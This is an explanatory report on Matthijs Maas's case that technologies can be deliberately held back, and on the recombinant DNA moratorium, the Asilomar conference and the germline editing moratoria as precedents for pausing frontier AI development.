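# Matthijs Maas on technological restraint: recombinant DNA and germline editing as precedents for pausing AI

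## Maas's argument that technologies can be held back

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, defines technological restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment. He has searched the history of technology for cases of it to help judge whether anyone could halt the development of advanced AI. He did part of that research at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, according to the centre's profile of him, and then joined the Legal Priorities Project. The project started at Harvard Law School in 2019, later narrowed its work to AI, and became the Institute for Law & AI, according to the institute's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*.

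Delay means that a technology arrives later than it could have, whether or not anyone chose that. A moratorium is an agreed or imposed stop to a defined activity, usually temporary and with terms for lifting it. Restraint is unilateral when one actor holds back alone and coordinated when several hold back by agreement. Self-governance means that scientists or companies agree limits among themselves, with little government involvement. The two biological precedents that people most often cite for an AI pause are both moratoria. The first, in 1974-75, covered work on recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. The second is a series of moratoria on germline editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants can inherit the change.

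Most versions of an AI pause would also be moratoriums. They would stop developers from making models more capable than today's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but people could keep using models already released. In 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month halt. Tens of thousands of people joined the call, which covered only systems more powerful than the model behind ChatGPT, according to Boston University's *It's Time to Push Pause on Artificial Intelligence, Says BU Philosopher*. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill that would instead stop the construction of data centres. Leicht opposes the bill in *Press Play To Continue* and expects it to crash the AI market, which would pause progress as well.

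A six-month halt falls well short of restraint in Maas's sense, which has no end date. The two are harder to tell apart when a proposal doesn't state the conditions for ending the halt. A commentary from the National University of Singapore (NUS) criticizes a later call for a pause from the AI company Anthropic for this omission, and asks what the pause is supposed to lead to.

### The case against inevitability

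Maas set out his argument in a short essay, *Paths Untaken*. The legal academic blog Verfassungsblog published it on 9 August 2022 as part of a debate on law and longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a leading moral priority. Maas starts with the computer scientist Bill Joy, who argued in 2000 that nothing would shield people from the worst future technologies and that the only realistic course was "relinquishment", or limiting the development of technologies that were too dangerous. Maas thinks Joy's picture of the dangers is dated, but he is still interested in Joy's question of whether anyone could carry out such a policy.

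Maas argues that the pressures against restraint do not settle whether AI can be held back, because history contains a good many strategically attractive technologies that somebody could have pursued and did not. Most people who have considered the question think AI cannot be held back. They say a company or state will not hold back alone, because AI promises too much military and economic advantage and because stopping would leave the field to less scrupulous developers. They say several will not hold back together either, because a worldwide ban on a fast-moving technology with both civilian and military uses would be very hard to negotiate, monitor and enforce. Maas accepts that these pressures are real, but if they were decisive, he would expect to find few such unpursued technologies.

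Maas asks whether restraint is feasible once someone has concluded that stopping is necessary, without assuming that restraint would be good. He notes that longtermists have generally wanted advanced AI to arrive eventually, because a safe version could bring great wealth and scientific progress and might help against other global catastrophes. On their view, permanently giving up the technology makes sense only under certain conditions, for example if the chance of ever aligning such systems with human values is astronomically small.

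Some of Maas's evidence concerns technologies that arrived decades or centuries late, and he gives six causes. Sometimes nobody noticed an easy improvement, such as the flying shuttle, which carries thread across the loom and appeared only in 1733, after five thousand years of weaving. Sometimes inventors and investors misjudged the law, as in England, where they neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Local taste can also delay a technology, as with the early electric car. So can government policy, as when the Tokugawa shogunate banned firearms in Japan for 250 years. Infighting among politicians and officials slowed India's nuclear weapons programme and the early Soviet work on intercontinental missiles. Finally, an earlier technical choice can draw money and attention away from the alternatives. Neural networks, the basis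 of today's AI, may have lost decades this way, because early hardware and funding favoured symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules.

Of these examples, only the shogunate's ban is a clear case of deliberately keeping a technology out. The others show that a useful invention can arrive later than it could have, for many different reasons. That is enough to refute the strongest form of the belief in inevitability, which holds that people build whatever they can as soon as they can. But it is little evidence about whether a government could stop a technology on purpose.

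### Technologies that someone gave up

The essay's list of deliberately abandoned technologies is more directly relevant here. Most entries are weapons or large state projects, and some fit Maas's own definition much better than others.

Radiological weapons, nicknamed "death dust", would spread radioactive material over an area without a nuclear explosion. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned them, although an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. This is about the best example on the list of rivals stopping without an agreement. A sceptic could object that they gave up very little. The Dutch specialist Van der Meer notes in *Not That Bad* (2011), a review of nuclear non-proliferation, that experts usually class such devices as weapons of mass disturbance because their destructive effect is relatively contained.

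Edward Teller, the physicist best known for his part in the hydrogen bomb, planned weapons on what Maas calls a "continent destroyer" scale, with a yield of ten gigatons, some 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. They were never built. So even during the Cold War arms race, countries did not develop every weapon as far as they could, although this may be because smaller bombs could already destroy any target.

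A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, a plan for a nationwide computer network that Maas describes as an early "internet". The media scholar Benjamin Peters's history of the failed Soviet networks, *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), examines how social and political systems shape technology. The example closest to AI is the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to develop "machines that think". DARPA dropped it in the early 1990s and moved the money to more applied computing, such as simulating nuclear explosions.

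Maas defines restraint as withholding a technology indefinitely, but in the cases of OGAS and the DARPA programme, one sponsor withdrew from a field that stayed open to others, who went on to build the technology. The Soviet Union went without its network, but the internet was built elsewhere. DARPA's decision delayed thinking machines for a while at most. This difference matters a good deal for an AI pause, because the standard objection is that others would carry on.

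In other cases, treaties or concern about danger helped bring about restraint. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Treaty commitments and concern about risks led the United States to forgo space-based missile defences such as Brilliant Pebbles and a range of exotic ways to deliver nuclear weapons, including a cruise missile with a nuclear ramjet engine.

### Forgotten cases and mixed motives

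Maas suspects that his list of cases of restraint is too short. People remember new weapons and failed arms control treaties, but a proposal that nobody built ends up as a footnote, if the records are open at all. He also thinks people misread many of the cases they do know. When a state turns down a promising technology because of its risk, its cost or moral doubts, later observers tend to assume that "the technology probably was never viable, and they recognized it", and that the state would have raced for it had it seen a chance, so they don't count the case as restraint. Maas likens the problem to the "anthropic shadow", the idea that survivors underestimate how often extinction-level disasters happen because such a disaster would have left nobody to record it.

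This is a sound reason to think that cases of restraint are undercounted, but it doesn't show by how much, and there may also be an error in the other direction. Officials cancel projects that really were hopeless too, and some will have preferred to cite safety or principle as the reason. A historian looking for restraint could take them at their word and count those projects as examples of it.

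Electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, and Maas attributes their decline to culture, because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. When he posted the essay on a discussion forum, one reader found this deeply implausible, arguing that batteries could not match the combustion engine until very recently. Average battery energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone, the reader said, and a cultural explanation would need numbers to show that it mattered beside a change that large. Another reader replied that the cultural and technical causes are hard to separate. Electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter journeys and needed no hand crank, and if buyers had cared more about pollution, investment might have followed and batteries might have improved sooner.

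The first reader has the stronger argument, unless someone shows that taste affected sales more than range did. But Maas classifies the electric car as a delayed technology, so his list of abandoned technologies does not depend on it. The objection weakens his case more when applied to that list. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for instance, were abandoned because of both risk and cost, and the essay does not say how much each contributed.

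Maas grants that the exact reasons technologies were held back are hard to determine, and that in some cases the people in charge did think the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant. In others he sees political instability, institutional infighting or diplomatic haggling. He finds real concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure only "in a few cases". The variety encourages him, because it means that technical failure is not the only thing that stops a technology and that there are several points where law and policy could intervene. But people who want to pause AI want to do so because of the danger, and by his own account only a few of the cases resemble theirs.

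### Counting the cases

The essay draws on a much longer list, which Maas, in forum comments posted as MMMaas, put at about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed far more analysis. He covered unilateral restraint, coordinated restraint and restraint imposed by outsiders, and he subjectively scored each case on how strong the restraint was and how well it would transfer to AI. In June 2023 he discussed the case studies on the philosopher John Danaher's podcast. The episode page, *Can we pause AI Development?* (2023), links to the list as an "incomplete longlist database".

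Maas wants these cases to inform an outside view of AI, which means judging a case by how often similar cases turned out a certain way, rather than by its own details. The list of successes refutes the claim that restraint never happens, but estimating how often it happens also requires knowing how many tempting and dangerous technologies people went ahead and built. With 160 cases of restraint, the rate would be far higher if people had built 200 such technologies than if they had built 20,000.

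Nuclear weapons are the only field for which Maas counts both the states that might have pursued the technology and those that held back. *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023), a literature review, reports that 74 states have at some time decided to build or use nuclear reactors, and that observers have at some point considered 69 of them potentially able to pursue nuclear weapons. Ten "went nuclear", seven ran a weapons programme and abandoned it, and for another 14 to 23 there is evidence that they considered using their nuclear infrastructure for weapons and decided against it. If these groups do not overlap, the rate of restraint depends almost entirely on which states one counts.

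| States included | Held back | Share | Share if South Africa counts as holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that ran a weapons programme | 7 of 17 | 41% | 47% |
| Those, plus 14 that considered and declined | 21 of 31 | 68% | 71% |
| Those, plus 23 that considered and declined | 30 of 40 | 75% | 78% |
| All 69 once thought capable | 59 of 69 | 86% | 87% |

South Africa has its own column because it built a nuclear arsenal and then destroyed it. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so Maas's ten almost certainly include South Africa and his seven abandoned programmes do not. Counting it as an abandoned programme instead would change each figure by a few points at most. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up weapons, which they had inherited from the Soviet Union, but including them would bring the total above ten.

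The bottom row is the least useful because it includes 29 to 38 states with no sign of a programme or of a decision against one, and a state that never considered the bomb did not restrain itself. The figures come from a 2014 article by van der Meer. *Forgoing the Nuclear Option* (2014), a summary of the article from his institute, Clingendael, raises the same doubt about whether these states actively decided or whether it was "just a non-decision".

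*Paths Untaken* counts some 31 to 38 nuclear programmes "undertaken or considered", most of which states abandoned. Ten states acquired the bomb, so the abandonment rate is 68 to 74 per cent. That majority depends on including programmes that were only considered, because most of the programmes states actually ran ended in a weapon. The lower abandonment rate among those programmes looks like the closer comparison for frontier AI, because the leading developers have been running theirs for years and a pause would mean stopping, which is harder than never starting. The nuclear count also measures how far the bomb spread after the first state had built it, and the bomb would have existed however many other states abstained.

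Even so, far fewer countries acquired nuclear weapons than people at the time expected. Forecasters in the first decades of the Cold War predicted 20 to 25 nuclear powers within a few decades, and van der Meer names Sweden, West Germany and Japan among the countries that many expected to get the bomb soon. He says the forecasters were wrong partly because they confused the capacity to build the bomb with the wish to have it. He gives considerable credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and to export controls, but admits that economic and technical barriers also helped and that it is difficult to separate how much each contributed.

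Maas also says that the record of restraint is better than rational self-interest would predict. That is open to dispute. Van der Meer (2016), in *States' Motivations to Acquire or Forgo Nuclear Weapons*, describes how realist scholars explain states' nuclear choices by their need for security. On their account, a nuclear programme can provoke a neighbour into attacking first or building its own bomb, so a state may hold back out of prudence. If they are right, the nuclear cases show self-interest at work, and they would carry over to AI only where a developer or a government had similar reasons to fear the consequences of pressing ahead. Specialists disagree even on the simpler question of whether a state's economic and technical means are related to whether it seeks the bomb. Van der Meer cites two chapters of the same 2010 book, one of which finds almost no relationship and the other a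 strong correlation.

### A backup strategy

Maas draws modest conclusions from this history. He writes that it offers no blueprint and that AI lacks several of the features that made restraint easier in the past. He argues that people should be somewhat less pessimistic about a halt, and that researchers should find out when restraint might be necessary and what could bring it about. He suggests that lawyers look beyond treaties to measures that change how policymakers see AI, shift the interests of rival institutions, or redirect investment in the hardware that AI depends on. He concludes that restraint is a "key backup strategy" in case stopping AI ever proves necessary to protect the long-term future.

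Maas published a disclaimer with the forum version, saying that he did not yet believe restraint was warranted, or that working on it compared well with other work in the field. He kept to this position after the campaign for a pause had begun. The abstract of a talk he gave in April 2023, Chalmers' *Pausing AI?* (2023), repeats the historical argument and adds that it does not make restraint for AI desirable at present, easy, or wise. *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, which sorts the field's approaches, lists "Containing" as one of several, with the slogan that actors should coordinate so that transformative AI comes late or never.

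Maas had planned to turn the list of cases into a fuller study. His page at the Institute for Law & AI highlights recent work on other subjects, mainly international institutions for AI and AI systems that follow laws and treaties. Others have also written about restraint, including Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself. His *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats "capability restraint" as one of three factors in developing advanced AI safely, along with progress on safety and the evaluation of risk.

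*Paths Untaken* does not mention germline editing or the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on terms for resuming recombinant DNA research. Maas's 2023 review lists Asilomar under temporary moratoria by scientists, separately from the cases he labels technological restraint.

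## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the Asilomar conference

Between July 1974 and February 1975, molecular biologists around the world put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA because eleven American scientists had asked them to. The National Library of Medicine, in *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

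### The experiments that raised the alarm

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, then an instructor on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, learned of an experiment planned in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. Berg's group wanted to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that grows in the human gut. Pollack feared the resulting bacteria might cause cancer in people. He and a colleague drafted a warning to the journals *Science* and *Nature* but never sent it, according to Pollack and Cobb's *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (2022). Berg heard about the objection and began asking others about the hazards. At a summer school in Sicily that year, about eighty people debated them with him over beer until midnight, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the episode.

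By 1972 Berg's group had joined SV40 DNA to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He stopped there because he could not be certain that he and his staff would be safe. Accounts differ on how much he gave up. Pollack and Cobb describe putting this DNA into *E. coli* as the aim of the experiment, but according to the National Library of Medicine's history, Berg never planned that step.

Berg had stopped only his own work, and other scientists soon went ahead. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer put an antibiotic-resistance gene on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their own chromosome. They inserted the plasmid into *E. coli*, which copied it and used the gene. Their method made it far easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists at a conference that summer voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the dangers, and the academy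 formed a committee led by Berg. Meanwhile, other laboratories were requesting the new plasmids, some for the kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up. He was "really shocked", according to TIME's *DOOMSDAY*. In April 1974 his committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and agreed to ask all researchers for a temporary stop.

### The letter of July 1974

*Science* published the committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), on 26 July. The signatories asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

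- **Type 1:** making plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that those bacteria did not already have. This type also covered plasmids with new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics.
- **Type 2:** joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself.

The signatories feared that altered *E. coli* could live in the gut and pass the new DNA to other bacteria, with unpredictable effects. In *Trust in Science*, Guttinger compares the case with the ban on germline editing and also puts this uncertainty at the centre of the debate. The signatories asked colleagues only to weigh carefully a further class of experiments, which put animal DNA into bacterial plasmids or viruses. Other work could continue.

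The signatories wanted the moratorium to last until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were adequate methods of preventing the new molecules from spreading. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

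The committee kept the list short partly so that other scientists would accept it, according to *The Asilomar Conference*, Katja Grace's 2015 case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Many scientists protested, and James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon changed his mind. Grace and the National Library of Medicine both report that everyone still complied, although nobody enforced the moratorium. It probably helped that Cohen and Boyer, the field's leading experimenters, had signed the letter, which applied to their own experiments too.

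### Four days at Asilomar

The international meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast from 24 to 27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). About 150 people attended, most of them scientists, along with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. Working groups on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms had assessed the hazards beforehand, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

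The mood was not especially fearful. Alex Capron, a lawyer who attended, told NPR that he remembers scientists queuing at a payphone to tell colleagues about the advances they had just heard of (Michigan Public, *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, 2025). On the last night, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained who might be liable if the research hurt anyone. Grace reports that the talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day. The organisers had expected no consensus and had meant to avoid a vote, but the participants insisted on one and backed the recommendations overwhelmingly. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg were among those who voted against.

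In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) replaced the moratorium with four levels of containment, matched to the estimated risk. Laboratory workers at the lowest level wore coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench, while those at the highest worked behind air locks, at negative air pressure, and showered on leaving. For riskier work, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that could barely multiply outside a laboratory, and vectors (carriers for the DNA) that could not easily move into other organisms.

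The new rules lifted most of the 1974 deferral but kept one part of it and added some experiments not on the original list.

| Experiment | July 1974 letter | February 1975 conference |
|---|---|---|
| Giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance | Defer | Allow, with moderate or high containment if the bacteria cause human disease |
| Cloning toxin genes | Defer | Defer |
| Joining animal-virus DNA to plasmids | Defer | Allow with moderate containment, in most cases only in weakened bacteria |
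| Putting DNA from warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Weigh carefully | Allow with moderate containment and weakened bacteria |
| Cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | Not listed as a class | Defer |
| Growing more than ten litres of bacteria that can make harmful products | Not listed | Defer |

The complete halt therefore lasted seven months. Much of the work with animal viruses had to wait longer, because the weakened bacteria were still under development when the conference ended.

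### The NIH guidelines and the cost of stopping

The NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976, two years after the letter. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3, named after the laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12. EK2 required a strain of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required feeding the strain to animals to confirm its safety.

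The guidelines were not law, but the NIH funded most of the research and could withdraw its money. Companies had no obligation to follow the guidelines, but according to Grace they complied anyway, more rigorously than most universities. Legislators proposed controls during the 1970s, but Congress passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned the research, then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists.

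The NIH had included a procedure for amending the guidelines, and it relaxed them as evidence came in. Within a few years, experience with engineered genes had shown that the dangers were minimal. Grace writes that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

The moratorium seems to have placed a modest burden on the scientists. They put important experiments on hold for some months and afterwards had to pay for containment and training. Because everybody stopped, nobody lost ground to a rival by complying. Cohen and Boyer still went on to receive the patent that launched the biotechnology industry. According to the National Library of Medicine's history, the moratorium slowed progress only briefly, and common rules then helped the work move ahead safely, so it is hard to say whether the technology arrived any later in the end.

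### How Grace judges the episode

Grace applies several tests of success, and the results differ. She concludes that the predicted dangers were not real, since scientists now widely agree that the research was fairly safe. The signatories may still have been right to worry, because a small chance of catastrophe can justify caution, and they did not necessarily think that harm was likely. Another test is whether the worry was reasonable given what scientists knew in 1975. Scientists still dispute this, and Grace found no strong evidence either way, but she tentatively sides with the majority at the time, who thought the concern worth acting on.

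The record on immediate goals is much better. Scientists observed the moratorium, the conference reached agreement, and laboratories followed the resulting guidelines. Grace cautions that people single out these actions in hindsight because they were important, so a high success rate is unsurprising. One measure fell short because the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed. The ultimate goal was to avert new hazards, but there were almost none.

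For AI, the most important question is whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger. Grace thinks they would have helped somewhat, but can't tell whether that would have been enough. She imagines organisms escaping about once a month, and safety rules that halve the chance of escape. The rules would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, they would delay that by about a month.

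She also considers what the scientists would have done if the experiments had looked riskier on closer study. They could have moved many experiments into a stricter class, and they did rule out a few altogether. But she is unsure that they would have closed a large part of the field because they agreed it posed a moderate risk to the public. Many of them wanted to get on with their experiments and keep outside regulators away, and a significant minority believed that nobody should ever constrain science. People also tended to think their own experiments were safe while doubting those of others. Pollack, who had first raised the alarm, said he would probably have rationalised his concerns away if his own work had been affected.

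Grace also identifies side effects. The episode improved laboratory safety, which had slipped as scientists from other fields began working with microbes without the necessary training. It also won the scientists public trust and helped them avoid regulation, which she considers a gain for them but not necessarily for society. However, it probably drew attention away from natural bioweapons.

The moratorium is therefore good evidence that scientists can pause research briefly and agree on rules for restarting it, but much weaker evidence that they would keep the pause in place if the danger proved grave, since they never had to.

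### Three headings in Maas's review

In his 2023 review, Maas places Asilomar in three categories that at first seem to conflict. He lists the conference among unsuccessful governance tools, as a "mixed success" of self-regulation by scientists and industry, alongside a failed attempt to write guidelines for nanoparticles. He cites Loke's comparison of self-governance cases for this. His list of successes includes the other two categories, temporary moratoria, for which he cites Grace, and soft law, meaning rules without legal force. He includes the recombinant DNA guidelines under soft law, citing a 2020 study by Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas.

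The three headings are about different questions, so one person could accept all of them. The first is about how well scientists and companies handle risk when they govern themselves, the second about whether scientists managed to stop, and the third about whether non-binding rules shaped what laboratories did afterwards. Maas uses the headings to organise other people's studies, not to argue for a verdict on Asilomar, and he states that including a work does not mean endorsing its conclusions.

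The episode is a delay rather than technological restraint by the definition in Maas's 2022 essay, because nobody proposed to withhold recombinant DNA indefinitely. The experiments that the conference still deferred in 1975 come closest to restraint, but the organisers ruled them out only with the bacteria and containment then available.

### The critics and Berg's defence

The historian Luis Campos, who helped organise a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar, finds that people remember the 1975 conference in three competing ways (Rice Magazine, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*). Some see it as a model of self-governance, others as a needless disruption of science, and others as elitist and exclusionary. Hurlbut's view in *Taking responsibility* (2025) is closest to the third. He sees the conference's legacy more in the idea that scientists should govern themselves than in any particular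 rule. He accepts that self-regulation may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but argues that it has produced distrust in the long run.

Sheila Jasanoff and colleagues make a more detailed case in *CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 article in Issues in Science and Technology written as scientists planned a summit on gene editing. They argue that the Asilomar organisers reduced a broad public question to the one risk molecular biologists knew how to handle, the escape of dangerous organisms from a laboratory. The organisers kept ethics and biological weapons off the agenda. The participants did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms because they felt unable to assess it. Nobody from the developing world attended. These omissions mattered once companies began selling genetically modified crops. Opponents destroyed research plots and boycotted products,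 and governments fought over import restrictions at the World Trade Organization. Jasanoff and colleagues see those conflicts as the public reopening questions the scientists had closed.

Critics object as much to who decided, because the people who set the terms for resuming the research were largely those who stood to gain from it. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy and "making it in private". Journalists were in the room, but that only partly answers his complaint, because they had no vote. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes the scientists' responsibility as something they performed in front of witnesses.

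The critics slightly overstate their case on scope. Jasanoff and colleagues write that the difference between laboratory and industrial scale did not enter the discussion, but Berg and colleagues warned in their summary statement of serious problems from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, and they deferred some large-volume experiments. They also used ecological disruption as a criterion for the stricter containment levels. The criticism holds better for ownership, access and the effects on farmers, which the statement does not mention.

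Berg defended the meeting in *Nature* in 2008, arguing that it had allowed geneticists to "push research to its limits without endangering public health". He also thought it succeeded because it stuck to plausible risks that technical experts could do something about, and because the press was there to show that it was not secret.

Research did flourish, and no disaster followed. But if Grace is right that the hazards barely existed, the good outcome is little evidence of whether the precautions would have protected anyone. Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, told Grace that this kind of conference does not suit disputes whose difficult questions are not scientific, such as the one over stem cells. Whether recombinant DNA was a purely scientific question in 1975 remains in dispute, though the later fight over crops suggests that it was not. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan,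 2024) describes a follow-up workshop in 2000, attended by many of the original organisers, where the participants agreed that the old model no longer fitted, partly because commercial interests in genetics had created conflicts of interest.

### A pause run by AI developers

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments as part of a proposed slowdown, the subject of the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). If Berg is right about 1975, developers could run such a pause themselves. They would name a short list of activities to suspend, state in advance what would end the suspension, negotiate in front of the press, and then restart with safeguards matched to the risk. This approach suits dangers that engineers can test for and contain. It doesn't support a pause meant to decide whether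 to build more capable AI at all, because the scientists at Asilomar assumed that the research would resume.

If the critics are right, such a pause would let the companies that profit from AI decide what counts as a danger and when it has passed. They could leave job losses or the concentration of power off the agenda, much as ownership and farming were left off in 1975. Blue and Hogan make this charge against the Future of Life Institute, which held a conference at Asilomar in 2017 to draw up principles for AI and called for a six-month pause in 2023. They argue that the process restricted public engagement and strengthened the industry's control over AI governance. The charge of self-interest would apply more strongly to a pause run by AI developers, because they sell AI models and the institute does not. On this view, somebody outside the industry would need a say in the agenda and the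 power to refuse a restart.

Both readings assume that the developers would stop. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, describes an AI slowdown as a collective action problem in which nobody wants to slow down unless everybody does. In 1974 a letter was enough to solve that problem for recombinant DNA, but the microbiologist Michael Imperiale told NPR that only "a very tiny number of people" were doing such work then.

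## The moratoria on human germline editing

The phrase "the moratorium on germline editing" can refer to three things. First, since 2015 groups of scientists have repeatedly asked their colleagues not to start pregnancies with edited embryos, eggs or sperm, a practice known as heritable editing. Second, many countries forbid heritable editing through laws or official guidelines. Third, some countries also restrict editing embryos in the laboratory without intending a pregnancy. Most of the scientists' calls do not cover this laboratory work, which has continued.

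### From the first calls to the edited twins

The calls for a moratorium began after CRISPR-Cas9, which dates from 2012, made gene editing cheap and easy. In this method, a strand of RNA guides a protein to a chosen place in the genome. The protein cuts the DNA there, and the sequence changes as the cell repairs the cut. With older tools, researchers had to engineer a new protein for each target site.

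In January 2015, 18 people, most of them biologists, met in Napa, California, to discuss the risks. According to *Trust in Science*, two articles that spring, in *Nature* and *Science*, called for a voluntary ban on clinical use. Berg and Baltimore, who had organised the 1975 conference, signed the *Science* article. The signatories wanted to discourage any attempt at clinical use while encouraging research on how well the tool worked. In December, almost 500 people attended a three-day international summit in Washington. The law professor Hank Greely, another signatory, wrote in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* that the call might start a process like the one in 1975, but that there were too few examples to judge how well such processes work.

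In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A court later revealed that there was a third child. He went to prison for three years and was fined three million yuan, about $430,000. He was convicted of "illegal medical practice", according to Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing*. The Chinese state imposed the punishment, as the scientists who had called for a ban had no power to enforce one.

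Greely (2019) names several scientists and ethicists, most of them at American universities, who had talked to He Jiankui about editing embryos. All said they had discouraged him. Several suspected that he might be going ahead anyway, and a few knew about the pregnancies months before the announcement, but none disclosed what they knew or suspected. Greely thinks they should have, though he recognises how hard it is to insist that people inform on others.

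The news broke as the second international summit, chaired by Baltimore, was opening in Hong Kong. Its organisers condemned He's experiment as irresponsible but rejected a moratorium. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* records that they thought the risks were still too great to permit clinical trials, but that it was time to define a "translational pathway toward such trials". Baltimore said that "draconian bans" would go against the goals of science, according to KQED (2018). When the summit opened, Feng Zhang, who helped develop CRISPR, had called for a moratorium on implanting edited embryos, but by the end he said he agreed with the outcome.

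More than 100 activists, bioethicists, scientists and others disagreed, and asked the summit to call for moratoria from governments and the United Nations. They noted that He had defended his experiment partly by citing a 2017 report from the US National Academies, which had concluded that trials "might be permitted" for compelling medical reasons if laboratory studies had first shown the procedure to be safe and there was no reasonable alternative. The experiment didn't come close to meeting those conditions. But the critics had identified a weakness in conditional bans, because someone eager to proceed may decide for himself that he has met the conditions.

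### The 2019 call and the national rules

In March 2019 Zhang changed position again. He was one of 18 authors from seven nations who called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical uses of germline editing, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges. Emmanuelle Charpentier, another CRISPR pioneer, also signed. They suggested about five years, but the proposal had no firm expiry date, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). Countries would join voluntarily and keep control over their own science. In a passage quoted by BioNews, they explicitly exempted laboratory research that did not involve transferring an embryo to a uterus.

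The US National Institutes of Health supported the proposal. Jennifer Doudna, another CRISPR pioneer, did not sign it. She objected that the moratorium could last indefinitely, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*. *Clinical Germline Gene Editing*, a letter published by the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, went further and backed a binding global moratorium on editing that results in births, until society had reached a consensus.

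No binding global moratorium followed, but many countries already had their own prohibitions. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues surveyed 106 countries for *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020) and found relevant policies in 96. The table combines their counts with the breakdown in *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, a statement from the Center for Genetics and Society, the advocacy group where two of the paper's authors worked.

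| Policy in the 96 countries | Starting a pregnancy | Laboratory research |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited without exceptions | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited with exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 | 11 |
| No policy on the question, or an unclear one | 21 | 62 |

Countries agree far more about editing embryos for pregnancy than about editing them for research. Of the 106 countries that Baylis and colleagues surveyed, 75 prohibited heritable editing and none explicitly permitted it, while most had no clear rule on editing embryos in the laboratory. The other 31 had no clear prohibition on heritable editing, and ten of these had no relevant policy at all. The survey also counted guidelines and codes as policies, and these may be harder to enforce than statutes.

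The national prohibitions are closer to technological restraint in Maas's sense than the scientists' calls for a temporary stop, because a law usually remains in force until it is repealed. However, the prohibitions mostly restrict the technology's use rather than its development.

### The ten-year call and the Columbia embryos

In May 2025 three organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing: the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, whose members include biotechnology companies. ISCT (2025) cited the lack of evidence on safety, the few uses that remain as other therapies improve, and the absence of an ethical consensus. The organisations wanted to strengthen laws against clinical use and to deny funding and academic rewards to researchers who defied the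 moratorium. BioNews noted that their statement has no legal force.

The organisations had little to lose from such a ban. Their members work mainly on somatic editing, which changes a patient's body cells without affecting descendants and has already produced approved treatments. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine warned in *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) that moving too early on heritable editing could damage the credibility of the whole field. Caution was therefore also in the organisations' commercial interest, though that doesn't make their safety concerns insincere.

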